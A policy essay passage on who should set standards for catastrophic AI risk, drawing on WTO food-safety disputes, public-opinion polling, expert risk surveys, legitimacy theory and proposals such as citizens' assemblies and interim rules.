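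Other scholars doubt that risk assessment can be a neutral test. In *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (2005), David Winickoff, Sheila Jasanoff and three colleagues argued that assessors make value judgments when they decide which harms to look for, what to compare them with and how to treat uncertainty. In British field trials, for example, researchers found fewer weeds and fewer of some insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because of the weedkillers that farmers could use on the GM crops. The trials measured this effect well, but people still had to judge whether it was a harm. A farmer might call it a success, while a birdwatcher might call it environmental damage because skylarks and other farmland birds eat insects and weed seeds.

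Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) traces such differences to national politics. American regulators mostly asked whether the finished product was safe. People in Britain also worried about the process of genetic modification, and many in Germany saw biotechnology as a programme that tied the state to industry. An American assessment could therefore be correct that a tomato was safe to eat without addressing a German critic's main concern.

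Winickoff and colleagues wanted trade judges to give governments more freedom where knowledge is uncertain and people disagree about what is at stake. A government can, however, create both conditions by funding a few doubters and stirring up public alarm. The 1998 ruling partly guards against this by requiring dissenting scientists to be qualified and to have investigated the particular issue. But that safeguard works only after someone has decided what the issue is, and the framing critics seem to be right on that point. Votes on Codex standards were close even after expert advisers had agreed, because the advisers had answered a narrower question than the one many governments were voting on.

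### Which lessons apply to AI?

The Codex votes are a warning about technical standards for AI. Some laws and codes refer to international standards or industry practice, so a committee's decision can gain legal force that its members did not expect. One or two votes could decide how many hazards are on a list, or what baseline is used to measure a model's help to attackers. Later readers would see only "the international standard". Publishing the vote and the minority's reasons would at least show them that the committee was divided.

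The hormone case also offers a way to combine common methods with different values. Suppose several countries agree on how to test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and they find that one model raises novices' chance of success from 5% to 8%. One country could restrict any model that adds more than two percentage points, while another could set its limit at five. They would reach opposite decisions without disputing the test result. Each would have to state its limit, and an equivalent of Article 5.5 would let critics ask whether that limit was consistent with the risks the country accepts elsewhere. For example, a government that blocks a model over a tiny risk of an epidemic should be able to explain why it licenses laboratories that pose a larger one.

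The 1998 judges wanted assessments of the particular risk, so they would probably not have accepted a ban on a particular AI model based on a general argument that advanced systems might seek power. Requiring such assessments is fair if regulators can get the evidence. But AI companies hold most of the information about their models, as the exporters did with MGA, and a regulator that had to prove danger without that information would lose for the same reason Europe did. Article 5.7 is a better precedent for such cases because it allows a temporary restriction and obliges the regulator to look for better evidence. The FRONTIER Act's temporary emergency orders have a similar design.

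The comparison is weaker on who bears the risk. People can avoid eating hormone-treated beef, and a country can stop it at the border. If Americans tolerate more risk from beef than Europeans do, the extra risk falls mainly on Americans. GM crops are harder to contain because their pollen and seeds spread, though usually not around the world. An engineered pandemic could reach every country, including those that had banned the AI model that helped cause it.

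This changes what happens when each country chooses its own level of protection, because a country can accept a risk that falls mostly on others. In an example with invented figures, a country with 4% of the world's population is deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful model. The model would save 1,000 of its citizens a year, but it would also create a pandemic risk that causes an expected 10,000 deaths a year worldwide. If the deaths fell evenly, only 400 would be in that country. A government that counted only its own citizens would see a net gain of 600 lives and allow the release, although the world would have a net loss of 9,000.

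WTO law would not help the other countries, because it limits how strict a government may be but sets no minimum. The Appellate Body noted in 2008 that members have the right to adopt food safety measures but "are not required to do so". This makes sense for beef, where the usual complaint is that a country has kept out a harmless product, but countries facing catastrophic risk from AI also need a way to complain that a neighbour has allowed a dangerous product.

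No treaty gives them that for AI, or requires countries to base AI rules on a risk assessment. The WTO has a separate agreement on technical rules for goods, which requires governments to use international standards as a basis for their own rules. It could cover AI in a car or a medical device, but it is less clear how trade law applies to a model that people use over the internet, and governments can invoke exceptions for national security. Even the food agreement has become much harder to enforce, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments, partly because it believed the judges were making law.

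## Do people and governments disagree about these choices?

The dispute over hormones in beef dragged on because Europe wanted more caution than the United States did, and no study could change that. If people everywhere wanted the same amount of caution about AI, few would have grounds to object to the value judgments in a safety standard. Pollsters have often asked people about AI, mostly in rich countries, and governments have signed several statements of their priorities, but very little of this evidence is about how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept.

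### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% against 54%). *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports nearly the same result from February (63% said too quickly and 2% said too slowly), even though Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did.

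AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritise. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed more on the environment and competition with other countries.

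Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another national survey of adults, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). It also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In the same poll, 81% called safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% chose innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

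How strongly people want to restrict AI development depends on the options a poll gives them. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. In an earlier poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Some of those people would probably have accepted a slowdown. Because the options affect the answers, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% were more excited than concerned. But in all five surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

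Whether Democrats and Republicans disagree also depends on the question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that favours regulation, calls partisan differences negligible and reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. These results are compatible, since a person can think a danger is moderate and still want a law against it. The gap is also fairly new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

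### Americans are not typical

In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled in 2026, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own account notes high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Many of the most fearful countries are rich and have many daily AI users, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

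The polling company Ipsos found a similar pattern across 32 countries in 2026. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's present effect on society was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most thought it was mixed.

These questions are about feelings, and someone in Jakarta who is excited about AI may be thinking of a translation app, so the answers don't establish that Indonesians would accept a higher chance of a pandemic than Canadians would. Still, given these answers, drafters shouldn't use American polls as evidence of what humanity wants. GovAI's research review, *What does the public think about AI?*, cautions against generalising its findings to other parts of the world.

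### How likely is it, and how likely may it be?

Most AI polls can't show whether people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a banker thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and would accept up to 15% for the sake of the benefits, while a nurse thinks the chance is 1% and would accept no more than 0.1%. If a pollster asks whether they are worried, the nurse will say yes and the banker will say no, although he thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as she does. If better research convinced both of them that the true figure was 5%, they would still give opposite answers because they accept different levels of risk.

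The psychologist Paul Slovic faced the same difficulty with older technologies. *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises studies in which he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, but the League's members ranked them 22nd.

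The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. Lay people expected nuclear power to cause very few deaths in an average year, so an overestimate of that number doesn't explain why they ranked it differently. But they expected an enormous toll in a disastrous year, a factual belief that the experts did not share. They also considered things that a death count leaves out, such as whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it threatens future generations. Slovic thought these concerns were legitimate. Cass Sunstein, in *Risk and Reason* (2002), was more inclined to attribute differences between experts and the public to mistakes, such as ignoring how unlikely a vivid disaster is. Both explanations could be partly right, and a ranking can't show how much of the difference each accounts for.

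Advanced AI has nearly every feature that raised lay rankings of risk in Slovic's studies. It is new, hard to observe, possibly uncontrollable, and imposed on people who didn't ask for it. This suggests that the public would be more alarmed than the experts, but AI researchers are also concerned, and they disagree enormously among themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Before the Harvard event in the 2026 paper began, its audience had a mean of 50.5%, but people who attend an evening on existential risk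 are not a random sample.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that such questions promote the idea they ask about. Still, experts' estimates vary too widely for wording alone to explain the differences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In the paper's survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. This is mainly a disagreement about facts, since LeCun disputes the probability of catastrophe and has not said he would accept a 99% chance of it.

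### Surveys that can separate the two

Surveys can separate facts from values by telling people the probability of a catastrophe and asking whether they would accept that risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that did this. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

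The first result is probably the best evidence so far of a disagreement about values. By the life-expectancy arithmetic that Bostrom uses, someone with 40 years left who took the offer would gain nearly 20 years and lose only 0.4 on average, even if the catastrophe killed everybody. Those who refused must have cared about something else, such as later generations or other people's consent, or else they didn't believe the promise. The last possibility is a weakness of the method, since only 23% of the same Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

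Support for the delay is harder to interpret. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its chance by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million lives in expectation. About 620 million people will die of other causes over ten years. If AI could have prevented more than about 58% of those deaths, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. Probably few respondents believed it could, and someone who did might have answered differently while holding the same values.

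Noetel's headline comparison is less useful for finding how much AI risk people would accept. In the survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Noetel says expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, or at least 600,000 deaths a year. That figure is an average that reflects a small chance of an enormous disaster, but these respondents may have been thinking of ordinary malfunctions.

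Researchers can also ask about likelihood and evaluation separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had experts and American voters rate how likely each of 18 risks was in the next decade or two, and how large its impact would be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Voters thought the risks were both more likely and worse than experts did. These ratings can reveal a disagreement about likelihood, but neither rating measures how much risk people consider tolerable. Coleman and colleagues came closer to measuring this in their study of lay judgments about extinction. They asked how probable extinction was, and how probable it would have to be for prevention to deserve to be society's top priority.

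*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate what AI might do within ten years. They judged how far they expected each development, how risky and how beneficial it was, and how they valued it overall, on scales whose averages can run from −100% to +100%:

| In ten years, AI... | Expected | Risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7% | 68.4% | −66.1% |
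| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1% | 57.2% | −45.8% |
| reduces our need for interpersonal relationships | −0.1% | 44.5% | −48.6% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | 42.3% | −43.4% |

In the last two rows, participants rated the end of humanity as less bad than people growing less interested in company, probably because they didn't expect humanity to end. They surely wouldn't prefer that outcome, so their beliefs about the facts seem to have influenced their evaluations, even though the researchers had asked about each separately. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compared Germany and China, has similar oddities, such as German participants who saw a very high risk in AI increasing social justice.

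*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used such ratings to compare the public with academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight when judging a development overall. The difference in weight is closer to a difference in values, though the table above is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

People who think a danger is equally likely may also differ in how much it concerns them. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race from any cause. Younger and older adults differed more in how concerned they were than in how likely they thought it was. Among adults under 30, 62% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over.

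### What governments say they want

The New Delhi declaration is mostly about development and access to AI, and refers to a voluntary charter for spreading AI resources more widely. Regional texts have a similar emphasis. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls for an Africa-centred approach aimed at development. The risks it discusses include bias against Africans, lost jobs, disinformation and the neglect of indigenous knowledge. In the *Santiago Declaration* (2023), Latin American and Caribbean governments called for AI that respects the region's languages and cultures, and for more say in global debates about AI.

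In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They called AI "a milestone opportunity" for development and asked for governance centred on the United Nations that respects national sovereignty and widens access to the technology. They also raised concerns ranging from biased systems to the effects on workers. China's domestic rules also treat political content as a safety matter, a position that Brazil and India did not adopt in the statement.

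These governments may care about catastrophe as much as others do. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley declaration. A government with no frontier developers can do little about a dangerous model in California, so it may focus its diplomacy on things it can get, such as computing power and training. Its people may also be poorer, and in Jones's model poorer people have reason to accept more risk for the same growth, even with the same attitude to risk. Some of the difference between Kenya and the EU may therefore come from circumstances rather than a deeper disagreement about values.

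The United Nations has so far created bodies that can describe these choices but not make them. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was set to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. The panel reports on both opportunities and risks, but its reports are to be policy-relevant and "non-prescriptive", so it has no mandate to say how much risk is tolerable. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, which leaves out some of the uses that could kill the most people. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, which concerns who should decide more than how large the danger is.

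### The five choices

People disagree about how much risk may remain, at least in Australia, where they split roughly in half over accepting a 1% risk in return for the same benefits. In the United States, large majorities want more caution than they see now, but people who agree on that could still want limits as different as one in a hundred and one in a million. No government has told the others what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

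The clearest evidence of disagreement is about which harms deserve attention. Official texts from Africa and Latin America emphasise harms that California's definition of catastrophe omits, and Americans rank protecting workers about as high as keeping AI under human control. Experts don't all agree with California's list either. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered judgments from more than 270 experts, and comments from participants stress inequality and the concentration of power. But hardly anyone in these texts or surveys argues that mass death should not count.

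People also disagree about whether preventing extinction should come first. Researchers have measured this disagreement directly in Britain, the United States and China, but its size is uncertain because people's answers change a good deal with the wording of the question.

Most Americans and Australians lean towards safety when pollsters make them choose between it and the benefits of AI. In 2024 Australians also preferred that their government prevent catastrophic outcomes over "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone", according to the University of Queensland. Governments that emphasise access might make the opposite choice, but nobody seems to have asked a representative sample about this trade-off in Africa or most of Asia, where giving up the benefits could matter most.

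Pollsters have barely measured public opinion on which capabilities should count as hazardous. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52%) or about autonomous agents (33%). That question doesn't cover whether persuasion should count as a hazardous capability, or whether testers should compare a new model with the internet of 2021. Companies and drafters of standards have settled those questions without knowing whether the public would agree.

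## What mandate do those who set catastrophe standards need?

Officials often have the right to make rules without asking the public. A highway agency can set a weight limit for a bridge without holding a vote among lorry drivers, because a legislature gave it the job and voters can replace the legislature. This right to make rules for others is called legitimacy, and it is distinct from the power to make them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) also distinguishes the right from the belief that a body has it. A regulator may therefore have the right to decide something even if it is widely distrusted, and a company may lack that right even if it is popular.

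Critics of content norms object that a few companies and governments decide a disputed question for people who never authorised them. The objection would be weaker if the answer were undisputed, because few people would care who gave it, or if people had authorised the rule-makers, because the losers would at least have had a say. The table applies this objection to the choices in a catastrophe standard, with a content norm in the first row for comparison.

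| Choice | Do people dispute it? | Who mostly decides now? | Can people who disagree avoid the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a chatbot discusses religion | Yes | AI companies and some governments | Often, by switching chatbots |
| How much risk may remain | Yes, on thin evidence | AI companies | No |
| Which harms count | Yes, except for mass death | Legislators and the European code's drafters | Rarely |
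| Whether extinction comes first | Yes, though answers shift with the wording | AI companies, by default | No |
| How much benefit to give up | Probably, but few surveys have asked | AI companies | Sometimes |
| Which capabilities are hazardous | Pollsters have barely asked | AI companies and drafters | Sometimes |

Only people who find the rules too strict can sometimes avoid them, such as a virologist who tries another chatbot when one refuses to answer. People who find the rules too lax can't escape the risk by switching chatbots. Catastrophe standards also have weaker authorisation from the people they affect. People who use a chatbot have at least chosen to use it, while most of the people an engineered disease would kill may never have heard of the model. California's legislators are accountable for their figure of 50 casualties only to voters in California.

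### The same mandate for both

On one view, catastrophe standards need the same mandate as content norms because the choices are just as contested. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal provide a theory that supports this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object to judging AI governance only by its results and hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. By that test, a committee that prevented a disaster could still have lacked the right to impose its rules.

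The field's narrowness strengthens this position. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report a talk by the researcher Shazeda Ahmed on the AI safety community's close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. People from those movements are far more likely than the public to put extinction first. At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical argument for including more people. If a system keeps optimising for some people's concerns and ignores other people's, those it ignores can end up worse off than before, because the system sacrifices whatever it does not measure. For example, a company that had to reduce only deaths from single incidents might move staff from suicide prevention to biosecurity. Audience members questioned how well the argument fits real systems, since it assumes the concerns are independent of one another.

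Nobody has settled what mandate content norms need, so requiring "the same mandate" for catastrophe standards could still mean very little. Anthropic once had a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, but speakers at the workshop acknowledged doubts about whether private companies should lead such exercises. A vote of everyone at risk isn't available either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that no worldwide political community exists to hold one, and that a federation of existing states would include many that are not democratic.

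### A weaker mandate, because the stakes are high

One could argue that AI catastrophe standards don't need full democratic approval, just as passengers on a sinking ship don't expect a vote on whether to board the lifeboats. On this view, nearly everyone wants to avoid mass death, and insisting on full approval could leave everybody unprotected.

Buchanan and Keohane give this position its best support. They argue that people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support, so legitimacy must ask for less than perfect justice. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Even the consent of democracies is not enough, since a weak country may have no real choice about joining, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. They propose three criteria instead:

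- The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- It broadly follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.

The more of these criteria an institution satisfies, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. How much people should expect of it also depends on how valuable its benefits are and whether there are acceptable alternatives. A body that was the world's only protection against engineered pandemics could therefore be legitimate despite serious faults.

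The lifeboat comparison is weaker for the disputed choices. Passengers may agree to obey the crew in an emergency and still disagree about how rough the sea must be to justify cutting their holiday short. High stakes alone would also not meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy. They presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and they want it to justify controversial policies in public and let outsiders challenge whom it answers to. They also presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it.

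### A mandate that varies with the choice

Since 1997 the British government has set a target for inflation, and the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. Economists know more than ministers about how interest rates affect prices, but have no special right to decide how much inflation the country should tolerate. On the same principle, experts would estimate the risk from an AI model, and a body accountable to the public would decide how much risk to tolerate.

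This seems the best of the three positions because it requires the strongest mandate where people disagree most. A ban on helping terrorists make a plague would need little more than competent drafting, but a limit on risk or a decision to give up medical benefits would need the approval of officials whom voters can remove.

OpenAI endorsed part of this in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) replies that officials would need to develop their own policies, since merely ratifying companies' proposals would not be democratic in spirit. Khan notes that the blueprint confines "safety" to the most severe risks, which is defensible but also convenient for a company that sells chatbots.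 Under the blueprint, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would also develop its methods with the companies it tests.

The experts' work also needs oversight, because classifying borderline test results involves value judgments. The accountable body could approve written rules for such results in advance, like the guidelines the Red Book recommended.

No arrangement for setting catastrophe standards gets authorisation from everyone affected, because future people can't authorise anyone. A parliament can decide how much its own citizens will pay for safety, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how much danger foreigners should bear.

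### How technical committees inherit the choice

Legislators often leave a contested word for somebody else to define. The EU's AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the technical standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The committee that writes a standard can thus use a number or a procedure to settle a question that elected lawmakers left open.

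*Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) uses examples from Europe, China and the United States to argue that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral. The people who write them make value judgments under political and commercial pressure. Admitting this weakens a standard's appeal, much of which comes from offering a single best formula for use everywhere. The narrow Codex votes on hormones had a similar effect, since governments that lost had little reason to treat the result as science.

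In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the European standards bodies had little experience with fundamental rights and that the European Parliament could not veto their work. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that more than half of the AI committee members it could identify came from companies or consultancies. One reasonable defence is that these people know how the systems work. Commission officials have also taken an unusually active part in the discussions, especially about rights.

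The committee missed its April 2025 deadline. That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote if they had already passed a public enquiry. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready.

Most of this work concerns ordinary products, not catastrophes. For the most capable models, companies can rely on the EU's code of practice, which lets them define acceptable risk themselves, but only until a European standard replaces it. A technical committee could then have to decide what risk is acceptable, and its members may face pressure to decide differently than they would have a few years ago. Yoo (2026) finds in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that policymakers in Europe, the United States, Britain and Australia increasingly approach AI standards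 with productivity and innovation in mind, and focus less on harm.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

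The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

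None of these commitments states how much risk is acceptable, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. An elected president asked for the accord, which gives it some democratic backing, but the companies will write the standards, and past practice is not encouraging. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every framework scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance.

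The government has also been much more coercive. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public use, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The centre argues that the administration now controls the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress. It adds that officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it. Withdrawing the models may have been right. But outsiders can't judge an unpublished framework, so it does badly on Buchanan and Keohane's test even if its contents are excellent.

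### Publishing the judgment and the reasons

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people can hold power legitimately only if reasonably competent members of the community can tell that their power is legitimate. The powerful therefore owe the public an explanation of their decisions. Lazar is writing about computer systems that help to govern people, but his argument applies equally well to the people who govern those systems.

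A regulator might publish a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance that a model contributes to a pandemic. It would explain why it rejected a stricter limit, record that a minority of its advisers wanted 1 in a million, and invite comments before the rule took effect. Khan points out that American agencies already have to follow a process like this when they revise binding rules, and that OpenAI's blueprint leaves it out. Companies could already do much of this. They have good reason to keep some test results secret, but publishing how much risk they are willing to accept would not help a terrorist.

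Publication also makes later changes visible. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies log and explain their changes. But people who read an honest explanation and disagree with it are still exposed to the risk.

### Asking ordinary people

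Lawmakers could put the question to a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen largely by lot who hear evidence and deliberate. South Australia's government did something similar in 2016, when it asked a jury of more than 300 citizens whether the state should store other countries' high-level nuclear waste. A royal commission had concluded that the state could do so safely and earn more than A$100 billion after costs. After six days of hearings and discussion, two thirds of the jurors opposed storing the waste under any circumstances, and the government dropped the idea the following year.

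The jurors doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. Nobody asked them to choose a probability, and these reasons suggest that many would have found that question too narrow. An assembly on AI might similarly accept a risk from a public laboratory and refuse the same risk from a company racing its rivals. That would be a reasonable answer, but it would not give engineers a numerical risk limit.

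Deciding whom to invite is also hard. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that lists the groups affected by driverless cars, including pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers. For an engineered pandemic, the list would include everyone. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would contain about 180 Indians and 40 Americans, and the US government would be unlikely to follow its decisions. An assembly would probably be more useful for informing a legislature than for replacing one.

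### A common floor and a review date

Countries that can't agree on one limit could agree on a minimum and let each government be stricter. Bank regulators did this in 1988, when a committee from a dozen rich countries set a minimum for the capital that international banks must hold. More than 100 countries, most of them without a seat on the committee, eventually adopted that minimum, and some set a higher one.

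A minimum international standard for AI would help when a government is so permissive that it endangers its neighbours, a problem that trade law ignores. But the freedom to set stricter rules is worth less than in banking, because people in a cautious country still face the risk from models released elsewhere. Letting countries set their own standards works better for harms that stay within their borders and for decisions about their own medical benefits.

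A review date lets people revisit a bad compromise, and Buchanan and Keohane treat the capacity for revision as part of legitimacy. The review can also become a formality, as with Britain's income tax, which is legally temporary but renewed by Parliament every year. A rule that expires automatically is riskier, because legislators may fail to agree on a replacement. In July 2023 the American rules for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed when Congress did not renew them.

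### Delay is also a choice about risk

All these procedures take time, and companies keep using their own limits until somebody sets a public one. The *Trust but Verify* report on California's law describes the dilemma: acting too early may entrench bad policies, and waiting may leave society exposed. Suppose AI adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 20 million people. In six months, experts working alone could write a standard that cuts the risk by 50%. A fuller process with an assembly would take two years and cut it by 60%.

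Suppose, using invented figures, that the quick standard saves 50,000 lives a year in expectation and the slower one saves 60,000. Waiting an extra 18 months for the slower standard would mean 75,000 more deaths, and it would then take seven and a half years to make up that loss. This comparison leaves out any value that people place on having a say. It also assumes that the quick standard works. If that standard also blocked useful medicines, adopting it early would do some harm too.

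Legislators can avoid most of this conflict by adopting the quick standard as an interim rule and replacing it when the fuller process ends. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal tests and definitions were ready, neither state nor federal rules would protect anyone in the meantime. An interim rule should therefore stay in force until its replacement is ready, even if that takes longer than planned. The experts would still have to choose a limit in the first six months, and companies would build their products around it before any assembly had met.
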